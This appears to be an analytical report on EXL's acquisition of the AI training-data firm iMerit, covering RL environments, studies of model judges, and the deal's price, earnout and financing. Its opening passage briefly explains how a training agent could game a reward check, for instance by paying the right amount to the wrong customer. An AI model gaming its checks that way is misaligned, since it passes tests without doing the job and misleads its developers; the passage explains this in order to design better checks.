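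When the agent stops, a program checks the copy's database to confirm that the payment is $7,000, that it went to the right customer and that the agent left all other claims alone. The agent gets a reward of 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. The supplier's software then resets the copy and the agent tries again, perhaps thousands of times, while the training program makes the successful sequences of actions more likely.

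Most of the human work comes before training. A claims specialist has to invent realistic cases, work out the correct results and think of ways an agent might pass the tests without doing the job. If the program checked only the amount, for example, an agent could send $7,000 to the wrong person and still earn the reward. Once the environment is finished, each further attempt needs only computing time. The supplier can sell an hour of a physician's time only once, but it can sell the same environment to several labs unless one buys exclusive rights.

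Good checks are hard to write. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known benchmark in which agents repair real software and a program tests the result. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using it, and that an examination of 138 of its problems found serious defects in 59.4% of them. Such defects would do more harm in training than in a benchmark, because they would reward wrong solutions or penalize right ones.

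Established suppliers moved into training environments in 2026. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs them and whose early investors included Mercor's chief executive, and Scale said it would train models in more realistic environments. Buyers also became more demanding. According to 虎嗅网, model developers now measure the benefit of a purchase by comparing a version of a model trained with the data to one trained without it, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. Passing such a test is better evidence of a supplier's quality than an advertised accuracy figure.

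### Feedback from models and programs

Environments reduce the human labour needed for training, as do two older methods described in the first section. With AI feedback, a model compares or scores answers in place of a worker. Automatic checks use a program to test the final answer or the code.

When the right answer is known but can be worded in many ways, a cheap model can check whether a response matches it. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compared the judgments of a very cheap Google model and a more expensive model on 1,176 answers. The two agreed on 97.6% of them. A manual review of the 28 disagreements found the cheap model wrong in 15 and the more expensive one wrong in 13. The review did not cover answers on which the models agreed, so it could not catch errors they shared. Even so, there seems to be little reason to pay people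 for this kind of checking.

Judging an answer without a known solution is harder. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental coach, reviews research in which strong models agree with people's preferences in general chat more than 80% of the time. It also lists persistent faults in model judges, which can be swayed by the order of the answers and tend to favour their own writing. A judge may also be highly consistent and still match human ratings poorly.

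Several studies have compared model judges with specialists, the comparison that matters most for iMerit's Scholars. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of high-stakes professional reasoning, two experts and several models graded the answers to 101 tasks by marking whether each answer met each criterion in a rubric. The experts agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.59. Two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts at 0.60, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.54. On this task a good model could replace a second expert, but experts had written the rubrics beforehand and so had already decided what a good answer should contain.

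*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had five experts and a model judge compare ten pairs of whole research reports written by AI, using only general criteria. Two experts chose the same report 58% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. The model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time and with the majority of the experts on eight of the ten pairs. Because there were so few pairs, the 68% figure has a wide margin of error, from 54% to 80%.

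*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a paper on training a model to write weather reports, reported a similar result. Three meteorologists labelled the same 100 claims as supported, refuted or neutral, and each pair agreed on only 46% to 57% of them. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, agreed with the meteorologists about as well as they agreed with one another. The researchers then used GPT-OSS as the judge in training, a job meteorologists would not have had time to do.

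Results like these are easy to overrate, because when two experts agree on barely half of the claims, a model that does as well as an expert still makes noisy judgments. A developer who wants a better signal would first have to ask the experts why they disagree.

Model judges did less well in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). Three experts compared answers in each of 100 samples, and the best judge, GPT-5-Thinking, matched their majority 75.3% of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro matched it 73.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27, against 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking. These figures imply chance agreement of about 64% for Gemini and 56% for GPT-5-Thinking, so more of Gemini's agreement was the kind a judge gets by favouring the more common verdict. All the judges were also stricter than the experts about whether an answer met a criterion,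 whereas Fan and Yoon's cheaper judges, described in the first section, were far too lenient. Without some human ratings, a developer can't tell whether a new judge is too strict or too lenient.

Human ratings can also improve a judge. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) had models review the quality of AI-generated feedback. With instructions alone, the models hardly agreed with people about the quality of the content (kappas between −0.02 and 0.08). After training on human labels, GPT-4.1 reached a kappa of 0.32, which is still low.

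Even choosing an AI model to judge another model's work may require specialists. For *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), three legal experts rated how well a model had extracted sentencing factors from 200 Chinese cases. Their ratings showed that Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, was a better judge than GPT-4o, perhaps because GPT-4o was trained on less Chinese legal text.

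### Will the demand last?

There is a good case that demand for human data will shrink. Three experts rating 100 or 200 examples can be enough to select a judge, which may then score millions of answers. In the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked as well as physicians' rubrics. Environments need little further labour once they are built, and 茄子 notes that some researchers expect them to replace human feedback in certain areas. Models also keep improving, so work that needs a specialist today may not need one next year. This has already happened to simple image labelling at iMerit.

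Suppliers could lose business even if the labs keep using as many people. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Reuters in 2025 that many labs wanted to employ labellers themselves to keep their data secure. Mercor depends heavily on a few buyers, and about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that make foundation models.

The best argument for continued demand for human data is that a new kind of task has no reference answers, tests or automated judge that anyone has compared with experts, so somebody who knows the work has to supply them. Developers need such people again whenever they move on to another profession. Risk is another reason to use experts in medicine or law. A judge that is right 75% of the time may be good enough to improve a model in training, but a hospital could hardly rely on it to show that the model is safe. Some questions, such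 as how much risk a patient should accept, have no answer that a program could check.

Spending so far supports this side. Mercor's daily payments to experts rose from $1.5 million to $4 million in well under two years, when model judges were already cheap and widely used. The headline of a November 2026 article in The Information, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, still described a growing market. Mercor's growth somewhat overstates the market's, since Mercor took customers from Scale, and it doesn't rule out a sudden drop once the labs have enough environments and rubrics.

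People will most likely do less of the scoring and more of the work that scoring depends on, such as inventing tasks, writing reference answers and finding the errors that model judges make. Total spending on experts could then rise even as the number of human judgements per model falls. A supplier of routine labels would gain little from this unless it also offered specialists.

Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% to 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, according to 茄子. Contractors, who now get two-thirds of revenue, would then get at most 44% in 2030. Mercor already spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. It also forecasts that AI start-ups and large companies in other industries will bring in more revenue than foundation model makers by 2028. Forecasts in fundraising documents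 tend to be optimistic, but Scale also expects its business of building AI applications for companies and governments to overtake its data business by early 2028, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026).

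## EXL's shift from outsourcing to AI, and why it wanted iMerit

EXL already serves the large companies outside the AI industry that Mercor and Scale hope to win as customers. It started in 1999 by running back-office work for insurers. Its chief financial officer, Maurizio Nicolelli, says in the transcript *ExlService at TD Cowen Conference* that it moved into analytics in 2006, when it bought a firm called Inductis. Insurance still brought in a third of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Healthcare and life sciences brought in 27%, banking and diversified industries together a little under a quarter, and international markets the rest.

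Such a client hands EXL a whole process. In the burst-hose claim from the first section, EXL's staff might open the file, check the policy, ask for the plumber's report and enter the payment in the insurer's system. EXL (2026) said on its July 2026 earnings call that it runs about 2,000 distinct processes for several hundred clients.

### What AI does to an outsourcer

AI agents can now do much of this work, and the effect on an outsourcer depends on how it charges. Suppose 100 EXL employees handle 300,000 claims a year for an insurer. If the insurer pays $30,000 per employee, EXL earns $3 million, and an agent that does half the work cuts that to $1.5 million. If the insurer pays $10 per claim, EXL still earns $3 million and saves half the wages, until a competitor offers to do the work for $7 per claim. By May 2026, more than 30% of EXL's revenue came from work it charged for by outcome,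 according to Stock Analysis' *ExlService Holdings Earnings Call Transcripts*.

EXL's managers argue that the company has little to lose from AI. They told investors in September 2025 that EXL ran few low-value call centres and did little software maintenance, the outsourced work that AI was already replacing (*ExlServices at Citi’s 2025 Conference*, 2025). Rohit Kapoor, the chairman and chief executive, gave a similar explanation in June 2026 for why outsourcers were growing faster than IT companies. He told Das that AI shortens software development, which is a large part of what IT companies sell but hardly any of what EXL sells (*Exl sees iMerit as gateway to foundation model training*, 2026).

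AI also creates work for EXL, because a general model can't take over an insurer's claims department on its own. Someone has to collect data from separate systems and break the process into steps. Fixed rules handle the steps that policy or regulation dictates, and a language model handles those that need judgement. Kapoor told analysts that EXL has to adapt this arrangement for each insurer, line of business and region, and that AI had so far reached only a small part of EXL's operations work. The need for adaptation slows both the automation that threatens EXL's outsourcing business and EXL's sales of the AI services that would replace it.

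EXL is still hiring. Kapoor told Das that headcount had grown by 7% to 9% a year over five years and would continue to do so. According to its press releases, EXL had more than 34,500 employees in December 2021 and more than 67,000 in June 2026, an average increase of about 16% a year. Some of that growth came from acquisitions. EXL still depends on adding people, so a sudden drop in the labour needed per claim would affect it greatly.

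### How much of the AI growth is new

EXL prefers to measure its progress by data and AI-led revenue, its own category for data and AI work, which includes operations work with AI built in. In the third quarter of 2025, this category made up 56% of total revenue and grew 18% from a year earlier. Its year-over-year growth rose to 21%, 28% and 30% over the next three quarters, and by the second quarter of 2026 it made up 61% of revenue.

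Part of this growth comes from relabeling existing revenue. When EXL builds AI into a claims process it already runs, the revenue moves from the digital operations category to data and AI-led revenue, even if the client pays the same as before. Digital operations revenue fell about 1.5% in the second quarter, which Kapoor said was "by design". He recommended looking at total operations revenue, with and without AI, which grew 10%.

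These figures allow a rough estimate of how much revenue moved. On the July call Puneet Jain, an analyst at JP Morgan, put operations work with AI built in at about 15% of EXL's revenue, or $89 million for the quarter. The rest follows from the shares and growth rates that EXL reported:

| Estimated revenue | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and AI work outside operations | $223 million | $274 million | 23% |
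| Operations with AI built in | $56 million | $89 million | 58% |
| Digital operations | $236 million | $232 million | −1.5% |
| **Total** | **$515 million** | **$595 million** | **16%** |

If all operations work had grown 10% and none had been reclassified, digital operations revenue would have reached about $259 million instead of $232 million. This implies that roughly $27 million was reclassified as data and AI-led revenue, which would have grown about 20% without it rather than 30%. Reclassification therefore probably accounts for around a third of the reported growth, though this is an estimate based on rounded figures.

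Growth of 20% is still impressive, and moving revenue between categories can't inflate the company's total, which grew 16%. The 10% growth in operations is the best evidence that AI has not yet shrunk EXL's original business. But Kapoor said the AI that EXL sells separately, as services and software, was "still a very small portion" of revenue. Much of the 61% comes from older analytics and data work, and from checking healthcare bills.

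### What EXL had bought before

EXL acquired some of that older work in July 2018, when it completed its purchase of SCIO Health Analytics for $236.5 million, before adjustments. SCIO had 1,100 employees and specialised in payment integrity, or finding wrong or fraudulent healthcare bills. EXL still names payment integrity as a major source of growth, and its healthcare revenue rose 22% in the second quarter of 2026. This suggests SCIO was a good purchase, though EXL already did some payment integrity work before 2018 and doesn't report SCIO's results separately.

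In December 2021, EXL bought Clairvoyant, a data engineering firm with about 550 employees, for $80.1 million in cash plus an earnout of up to $20 million. EXL's *Form 8-K* (2021) gives Clairvoyant's annual revenue as $37.9 million, so the cash price was about 2.1 times revenue. EXL expected the acquisition to raise its adjusted EPS in 2022. The data management business that Clairvoyant strengthened was growing faster by mid-2026, but EXL had also bought ITI Data, a data management firm, in 2024. Stock Analysis mentions that purchase but gives no price. How much of the earnout EXL paid for Clairvoyant would be a better measure of the deal's success than the growth of a business that includes both firms.

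SCIO sold to health plans, and Clairvoyant to banks, retailers and healthcare companies, so EXL knew the customers. It had also worked closely with Clairvoyant before buying it. iMerit brought frontier labs as customers, which EXL had not served before, and Kapoor told Das the deal was EXL's first purchase of a capability for training foundation models. EXL's experience with earlier acquisitions is therefore less useful here than it would be if EXL were buying another data engineering firm.

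### Frontier labs as clients

EXL's announcement put iMerit's relationships with foundation model builders first. The value of these relationships depends on the labs continuing to buy from iMerit under its new owner, and preferably buying more. EXL employs clinicians and insurance claims handlers, and labs pay for such knowledge when they write rubrics or build simulated workplaces. EXL also runs several claims departments, so it would be a reasonable choice for a lab that wanted a realistic copy of one.

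However, labs can switch suppliers, as Scale found in 2025, and iMerit has grown much more slowly than Mercor. iMerit should grow faster under EXL if what it lacked was EXL's size, but a parent company with 67,000 employees may not help much if labs preferred Mercor for its specialists or its speed.

Another concern is that a few labs may supply most of iMerit's revenue. On the July call, David Koning, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, asked which industries the revenue came from. Kapoor said most of it would fall into EXL's diversified industries category, which includes frontier labs, and that healthcare was also a meaningful part. EXL gave no figure for any single customer, and the category may also include makers of self-driving cars, so his answer doesn't show that labs supply more than half.

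If three labs supplied 60% of iMerit's $59 million in annual revenue in equal parts, each would pay about $12 million a year. Losing one would cut iMerit's revenue by 20%, about as much as EXL expected it to grow in a year, but would cut EXL's by only 0.5%. Relying on a few customers is therefore a serious risk to iMerit and to sellers waiting for an earnout, but hardly to EXL as a whole. The labs may split their spending much less evenly, which would make the largest one more important.

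### Early knowledge, and whose it is

EXL also promised that it and its clients would benefit from "early insight into how models are trained, fine-tuned and improved". In the same announcement, iMerit's founder, Basu, talked about bringing insights from iMerit's work with AI companies to other businesses. This is the most awkward of EXL's reasons because iMerit has confidentiality agreements with its customers.

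Suppose a lab hires iMerit to improve an unreleased model's handling of insurance claims. Over three months, iMerit's specialists would learn several things of very different sensitivity:

| What the specialists learn | Value to EXL | Could EXL use it? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab plans to sell a claims product next spring | High, since EXL sells claims services | No, unless the lab agrees |
| The unreleased model often misreads exclusions for slow leaks | High, when advising insurers on which model to buy | Probably not before release |
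| An answer with the wrong payout should score zero, however well it reads | Moderate | Usually, as general professional skill |
| Two reviewers should mark a sample separately | Low, since it is standard practice | Yes |

The judgements in the last column are based on typical agreements, and iMerit's actual contracts may be stricter. Most of what EXL can safely use is skill in writing rubrics, choosing specialists and checking their work. That skill is valuable because few insurers have anyone with it. But it isn't especially early knowledge, which the labs own, and EXL could have acquired it by hiring experienced people.

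EXL is a less obvious threat to a lab than Meta was, since it doesn't build frontier models, but it does compete with some of iMerit's customers. Kapoor told analysts that a national health plan had compared EXL's AI agent with one from a leading hyperscaler (a giant cloud company), and that EXL's had won on every measure. iMerit counts such companies among its customers, and if one of them pays iMerit to find the weaknesses of its healthcare agent, it won't want EXL's sales team to see the results.

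EXL could deal with this by keeping lab projects on separate systems, barring the people who work on them from related EXL projects for a time, and letting customers audit the arrangement. Its announcement includes no such commitments, though its customer contracts, which are private, may. Strict separation would reassure the labs but would also prevent most of the sharing that EXL advertised.

### Small models for regulated industries

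Kapoor told Das that businesses would move towards specialised and small language models, because general models lack the context of their work. He put the most weight on this prediction. A small language model has far fewer parameters than a frontier model, so it costs less to run and can fit on a company's own computers, which lets a bank or hospital keep its records in-house. iMerit's specialists would supply the examples and rubrics for training such a model and test it before anyone relied on it.

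On the July call, Kapoor cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that more than half of businesses' uses of generative AI will rely on open-source models by 2028, compared with less than 10% today. The forecast only partly supports his argument. Anyone can download and adapt an open model, but many are large, and a business may use one without changing it. EXL benefits from the shift only if clients pay to train or test the models.

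One reason to train a small model is to save money, but another of EXL's services could shrink that saving. An insurer with a million claims a year (the figures are again invented) might pay 50 cents per claim for a frontier model and 10 cents for a small one, so the small model would save $400,000 a year. If training it cost $800,000, the insurer would recover that in two years. But Kapoor also said that EXL can cut the amount of text clients pay for their AI systems to process by as much as 80%. An 80% cut for both models would lower their costs to 10 cents and 2 cents per claim and the saving to $80,000 a year, so the insurer would need ten years to recover the cost of training.

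Two years is a long time for a model to stay competitive. A new frontier model may do better on insurance claims without special training, and the insurer would then have paid for a specialized model that is worse. Privacy is a stronger reason than cost to use a specialized model, especially for hospitals, although a company can also run large open models on its own machines if it buys enough of them.

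EXL was already investing in language models for particular industries in 2024, according to Stock Analysis, so it had some experience of its own before it bought iMerit. But it does not rely only on small models. In November 2026 it bought the consultancy Aimpoint Digital, partly for its knowledge of Anthropic's platform, as Odisha Diary's *EXL acquires data and AI consulting market leader Aimpoint Digital* (2026) reports. That purchase makes sense if many clients will keep using frontier models.

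iMerit's testing work would be useful in either case. An insurer needs to know how often a model gets the payout wrong whether it trains the model itself or rents it from a lab. Evaluation is therefore a safer source of income for EXL than training small models, even though EXL's managers talked more about the latter.

### Ango Hub inside EXL's own software

EXL said it would connect Ango Hub to its EXLerate.ai, EXLdata.ai and EXLdecision.ai platforms, which it uses to build and run AI agents and to prepare data for them. It didn't explain how the connection would work. In one likely version, an agent would draft a decision on each claim, and one of EXL's claims handlers would approve or correct it. Ango Hub would record the correction and the reason for it, send disputed cases to a senior specialist, and export the results as training examples or test questions for the next version of the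 agent.

This is probably the best fit between the two companies. An AI lab has to pay specialists to invent insurance cases, while EXL's staff handle real ones every day. If they correct 5% of an AI agent's 10,000 draft decisions, EXL gets 500 examples of the agent's mistakes for little more than the cost of recording them. The 9,500 approvals are less informative because a busy claims handler may approve a plausible draft without checking it.

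EXL needs an insurer's permission to train on its claims, because the insurer owns them and they contain customers' personal details. An insurer may not want its corrections to improve a competitor's agent. Without permission to pool examples across clients, EXL would have to collect them separately for each one. Judging by how much Kapoor says EXL has to customise each project, even pooled examples would transfer imperfectly from one insurer to another.

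EXL could also have licensed annotation software, so Ango Hub alone hardly justifies buying iMerit. Software combined with people who know how to use it is harder to get without an acquisition. EXL still has to persuade existing clients to buy the new service, and it has been weak at selling across its own divisions. When an analyst asked on the July call about selling to American clients' overseas businesses, Kapoor conceded, "We have not been able to do a good job of that."

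### Robots and self-driving cars

The announcement also listed mobility, autonomous systems and physical AI (AI that controls machines such as robots) as markets EXL would enter. iMerit has long labelled driving data, and its website has a more recent case study on robots in shops, *Scaling Robot Vision for Autonomous Retail Operations*. Kapoor told Das that EXL was looking for skills in visual computing and in data that combines several types, such as images and text, and iMerit has both.

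EXL's contribution to iMerit's robotics and vehicle work is less clear. Its staff know insurance policies and medical bills, which is little help in drawing boxes around cyclists in a LiDAR scan. Few of its existing clients build robots, so they give it no advantage either. iMerit could do well in this market, but it would probably do about as well without EXL. When Kapoor listed iMerit's sources of revenue in July, he named AI labs and healthcare but not vehicles.

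iMerit's image work may also bring a smaller benefit by helping EXL sell to its existing clients, since insurers receive photographs of damaged cars and roofs, and hospitals produce scans. This argument seems more convincing than the one about robots, though EXL doesn't make it in its announcement.

### What EXL told investors, and how they reacted

EXL's managers discussed the purchase on a conference call on 24 June 2026. According to Quartr's summary, they expected "significant revenue synergies" (extra sales from owning both businesses), especially in healthcare and other regulated industries. They also said the deal would speed up EXL's growth without much effect on near-term profit. The summary gives no amount or date for the extra sales, so the forecast is hard to check. It also mentions no planned cost savings, so EXL has to recover the purchase price through growth.

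EXL's shares were already doing badly. They fell 7.8% on 13 May, although the company had just reported revenue growth of 13.8%, according to MarketBeat's *ExlService (NASDAQ:EXLS) Trading Down 7.8%*. On 18 June they fell another 6.9% and closed at $25.93. When a company's shares fall while its sales rise, investors usually doubt its future, and EXL's investors probably worried that AI would eventually replace outsourcing.

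The purchase did little to settle this at first. A few days after the announcement, the shares stood at $26.00, almost unchanged from 18 June and down 36.9% for the year, according to an article on Webull, a share-trading platform. The article raised questions about how EXL would integrate iMerit and the effect on its costs. The small reaction is unsurprising, since iMerit's revenue was only about 2.5% of EXL's. EXL had also spent $179 million buying its own shares in the first half of the year, at an average price of $30.90. This was slightly more than the upfront price of iMerit.

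Professional analysts were more optimistic than the market, even before the deal. Stock Analysis' *ExlService Holdings Stock Forecast* (2026) lists an average price target of $41.75 from nine analysts on 18 June, with a low of $35 and a high of $46. *Needham & Company LLC Forecasts Strong Price Appreciation for ExlService (NASDAQ:EXLS) Stock* (Williams, 2026) reports that the brokerage Needham raised its target from $40 to $45 on 29 July. The new target was 24.93% above the share price, which implies a price of about $36. The shares had therefore risen almost 40% in a month, far more than a purchase of this size could explain.

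On the earnings call that day, seven analysts asked questions, and only Koning asked specifically about iMerit. The others asked about AI demand, profit margins and overseas sales. David Grossman, of the investment bank Stifel, pointed out that EXL's forecast implied slower growth in the second half of the year despite its strong results. Kapoor answered that the economy was unsettled, that clients found AI hard to adopt, and that integrating iMerit would take up some of management's attention. EXL had just raised the midpoint of its 2026 revenue forecast by $88 million, and iMerit accounted for only about $30 million of that.

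## The June 2026 agreement and what its price implies

On 22 June 2026, EXL agreed to pay iMerit's owners $170 million in cash at closing, which is 55% of the announced price. The other $140 million depends on what happens over the next two years.

The main public source for the terms is ExlService's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. EXL filed it under "other events", not under the heading for material agreements. It attached only its press release, so the contract, including the exact milestones and the size of the escrow, is not public. EXL's choice of heading suggests that it did not consider the purchase material for a company of its size, although Kapoor called it "a transformational pivot" on EXL's July call. The upfront price was about a tenth of EXL's total assets.

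### The upfront payment and its safeguards

The buyer is Clairvoyant AI, which EXL bought in 2021. Buying through a subsidiary helps keep iMerit's debts and lawsuits away from the parent company. But it also means Clairvoyant could owe the sellers up to $140 million and be unable to pay. EXL signed as guarantor, so it has to pay if Clairvoyant can't.

Clairvoyant agreed to buy all of iMerit's shares and other equity, not just selected contracts and equipment. iMerit stays the same legal company, which makes it easier to keep its customer contracts. It also keeps any past liabilities, such as unpaid tax, including undiscovered ones.

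The $170 million price changes with iMerit's debt, cash and working capital on the closing date. Working capital is roughly what customers owe the company minus the bills it has yet to pay. Suppose, for illustration, that iMerit has $5 million of debt and $3 million of cash, and its working capital is $2 million below the agreed level. In a typical contract, EXL would then pay 170 − 5 + 3 − 2, or $166 million. If the price depended on cash but not working capital, the sellers could increase iMerit's cash, and so the price, by delaying payments to suppliers until after closing, and EXL would inherit the unpaid bills.

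Part of the price goes into escrow, an account that a third party controls. The money is for later corrections to working capital and certain claims by EXL, such as for a newly discovered liability that the sellers promised to cover. Without the escrow, EXL might have to recover money from investment funds that had already paid it out to their own investors. One representative acts for all the sellers, so EXL does not have to negotiate with each of them.

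The companies also had to wait for antitrust clearance. In the United States, the parties to a large acquisition notify the government and usually wait 30 days, so that officials can challenge a deal that would harm competition before it closes, when it is much easier to stop. This purchase was unlikely to cause concern because EXL had never sold training data to frontier labs, but the two companies still had to operate separately until closing.

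The agreement allowed the parties to withdraw if the deal had not closed by 20 September, 90 days after signing, subject to some extensions. A long delay can hurt a company like iMerit, because customers may hold back projects and employees may look for other jobs. The buyer also takes a risk, because it would still have to pay a price set months earlier. The parties could also end the agreement by mutual consent, after a serious breach that the other side failed to fix, or if a final order prohibited the purchase. They closed the deal 39 days after signing.

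Some of iMerit's managers and sellers signed non-solicitation agreements, which stop them from luring away employees or customers, and restrictive covenants, which usually stop them from joining or starting a competitor for a few years. Without these agreements, a founder could sell the company, hire back its best people and seek business from the same labs. The agreements bind only the people who signed them, so they would not stop an ordinary project manager from leaving for Mercor. EXL also made new job offers to certain employees.

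### Pay for staying

EXL describes the $140 million as "cash incentives and earnouts" but has not disclosed the split between them. A shareholder can receive an earnout without working at iMerit. An incentive may be a bonus for an employee who stays for two years, which would be pay for work and not part of the price of the company.

One possible source of the incentives is iMerit's employee stock options, which give employees the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Bar & Bench's *Trilegal, Sheppard act on $310 million acquisition of iMerit by EXL* (2026) reports that iMerit's Indian law firm, Trilegal, advised on the treatment of these options. If an employee can buy a share for $2 and the deal values it at $10, the buyer can pay the employee the $8 difference. Buyers often replace options that employees have not yet earned with cash bonuses for those who stay. It is unknown whether EXL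 did this.

If incentives made up, say, $40 million of the total, EXL would pay at most $270 million for iMerit itself. The $40 million would be a staff cost of about $20 million a year, which is a lot for a business of this size.

### How the earnout divides the risk

According to Quartr, the earnout depends on iMerit's revenue and profit. An earnout lets a deal go ahead when the buyer and seller disagree about the company's prospects. iMerit's owners could argue that demand for expert feedback was soaring, and EXL could reply that iMerit had grown slowly for years. EXL pays the higher price only if the owners turn out to be right.

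Suppose EXL could choose between a fixed price of $240 million and the actual terms, and that the whole $140 million is an earnout. The values of iMerit in this table are invented:

| How iMerit does | Value to EXL | EXL's gain at a fixed price | Price with the earnout | EXL's gain with the earnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly | $180 million | −$60 million | $170 million | $10 million |
| As expected | $240 million | 0 | $240 million | 0 |
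| Very well | $320 million | $80 million | $310 million | $10 million |

EXL bears all the risk at the fixed price, but its result hardly changes with the earnout, under which the sellers receive between $170 million and $310 million.

In practice the protection is less complete, because two years of results are an imperfect guide to a company's value. iMerit could meet every target and lose its largest customer a month later, after EXL had paid in full. The sellers also bear risks they no longer control. If a cloud company left iMerit because EXL competes with it, the sellers could lose part of their earnout. iMerit's former investors have little influence over the results, unlike its managers.

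### How an earnout can distort decisions

An earnout rewards sellers for whatever the contract measures. Suppose the sellers receive $40 million if iMerit's revenue reaches $80 million in the first year, and nothing if it falls short. With a month to go, revenue is $79 million. The managers could take on $1 million of routine labelling that costs $1.5 million to deliver. EXL would lose $500,000 on the work and also owe the sellers the $40 million.

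A sliding scale reduces this temptation. If the sellers instead received $2 million for every $1 million of revenue above $60 million, they would still get $40 million at $80 million of revenue, but the last $1 million of sales would earn them only $2 million. The sellers could still gain from sales made at a loss, so a profit target is also useful.

Profit targets also have a weakness, because managers can meet them by making cuts that hurt the business later. iMerit could save wages immediately by no longer having two people label the same sample of frames, and customers might not notice the additional errors for months. iMerit could also postpone improving Ango Hub or hiring new specialists until the two years were over.

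An earnout can also discourage the cooperation that EXL wants. Suppose EXL's healthcare division wins a $3 million hospital project and needs 20 of iMerit's physicians. If all the revenue counts towards the healthcare division's results, iMerit's managers will prefer to keep the physicians on an AI lab's project. Quartr describes the earnout as aligning incentives and integration over two years, but this is true only if the contract gives iMerit credit for its share of joint work.

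EXL could distort the results too. As the owner, it decides how much of its spending on offices, software and management to charge to iMerit, and every extra dollar reduces the profit that counts towards the earnout. It could also delay a joint contract until after the last measurement date. Buyers and sellers usually try to prevent this by fixing the accounting rules in the acquisition agreement and giving the sellers a right to challenge the figures. Disputes are still common, especially when the buyer combines the two businesses before the earnout ends.

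### What EXL paid for each dollar of revenue

The table compares three possible totals with iMerit's revenue of $59 million for the year to March 2026:

| Payments | Total | Total divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront only | $170 million | 2.9 |
| Upfront and half of the later payments | $240 million | 4.1 |
| Upfront and all of the later payments | $310 million | 5.3 |

Even the highest ratio is far below the 20 or more times revenue at which investors valued Scale and Surge. It also overstates how expensive the deal would be, because EXL pays the full amount only if iMerit meets its targets, and revenue should be higher by then. For example, if full payment required annual revenue of $100 million, EXL would have paid 3.1 times that revenue.

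The middle row is an assumption, because nobody outside the deal can say how likely each payment is. ExlService's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter says that EXL values earnouts from earlier purchases with a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many possible futures for the acquired business, calculates the payment in each and takes the average. If the sellers received nothing in 40% of the simulated futures, half of the $140 million in 35% and all of it in 25%, the average would be $59.5 million. The total price would then be about $230 million, or 3.9 times revenue, before any discount for the delay in payment.

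These estimates can change a lot. In the second quarter of 2026, EXL raised its estimate of what it would owe for its 2024 purchase of ITI Data from $5 million to $8 million. An increase usually means the acquired business is doing better than the buyer expected.

iMerit was fairly expensive compared with EXL's past deals. EXL paid 2.1 times revenue in cash for Clairvoyant, or 2.6 times including the maximum earnout. Later payments make up 45% of the maximum price for iMerit, compared with 20% for Clairvoyant. EXL was probably less sure of iMerit's future, which would be reasonable because iMerit's market was changing quickly.

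iMerit also cost more per dollar of revenue than EXL itself did on the stock market. At $26 a share, the price a few days after the announcement, EXL's shares were worth about $3.9 billion. Adding its net debt gives about $4 billion, or 1.7 times the revenue it expected for 2026. A buyer can justify paying a higher ratio than its own if the business it buys will grow faster or become more profitable.

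### The July forecast

The price looks lower against the forecast that EXL (2026) gave on 28 July, three days before closing. EXL expected $28 million to $32 million in revenue from iMerit in the five months to December, an annual rate 14% to 30% above the $59 million. At the midpoint of $72 million a year, the upfront price is 2.4 times revenue and the full price is 4.3 times.

The comparison is rough. Training data work often comes in large projects that start and stop, so a single $2 million project in those five months would add $4.8 million to the annual rate, or eight percentage points of growth. The $59 million is also unaudited, and EXL may record some revenue differently from iMerit. Managers also have good reason to be cautious in their first forecast for a new acquisition, because investors would notice a shortfall.

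Growth of 14% would be about the same as EXL's own, which the company expected to be 13% to 14% in 2026 on an organic, constant-currency basis. iMerit would therefore have to grow near the top of its range to make much difference to the group's growth rate. Its roughly $30 million was little more than 1% of the $2.39 billion to $2.415 billion in revenue that EXL forecast for the full year. EXL raised that forecast after third-quarter revenue of $634 million, according to Disrupts' *EXL hits 20% revenue growth as AI-led services reach two-thirds* (2026).

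### A cent a share

EXL's chief financial officer, Nicolelli, said on the July call that the purchase would reduce adjusted EPS for 2026 by $0.01, less than half a percent of the $2.25 to $2.29 forecast for the year. The reduction gives a clue to iMerit's profitability, which EXL has not published.

EXL has about 154 million shares, so one cent per share is $1.5 million after tax, or about $2 million before tax. If EXL borrowed the whole $170 million at 5%, the rate on its existing credit line, interest for five months would be about $3.5 million. iMerit would then have to earn about $1.5 million before interest and tax to bring the net cost down to $2 million. On revenue of $30 million, that is a 5% margin, compared with EXL's adjusted operating margin of 19.7% in the second quarter.

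Because EXL rounded its figure to the nearest cent, the true margin could be from about 2% to 9% on the same assumptions. It could be higher if EXL counted retention pay among iMerit's costs. Even so, the deal apparently depends on improving iMerit's profit as well as its sales. At a 5% margin, annual revenue of $72 million yields $3.6 million in profit, and the upfront price is 47 times that. At EXL's margin, the same revenue would yield about $14 million, reducing the multiple to 12.

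Adjusted EPS also leaves out some costs of the deal. It excludes the $1.9 million EXL had already spent on the acquisition in the second quarter, about a cent a share before tax, and any changes in the estimated earnout. If iMerit did so well that EXL expected to pay the sellers an extra $20 million, EXL's reported profit would fall by that amount, but adjusted EPS would include iMerit's stronger earnings without the extra payment.

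### Where the money was to come from

EXL planned to pay with cash and borrowing. On 30 June it had $284 million in cash and short-term investments and $381 million of debt, for net debt of $97 million. But $249 million of the cash was abroad, and EXL might have to pay tax to bring it home. That left about $35 million in the United States, so EXL probably had to borrow most of the upfront price.

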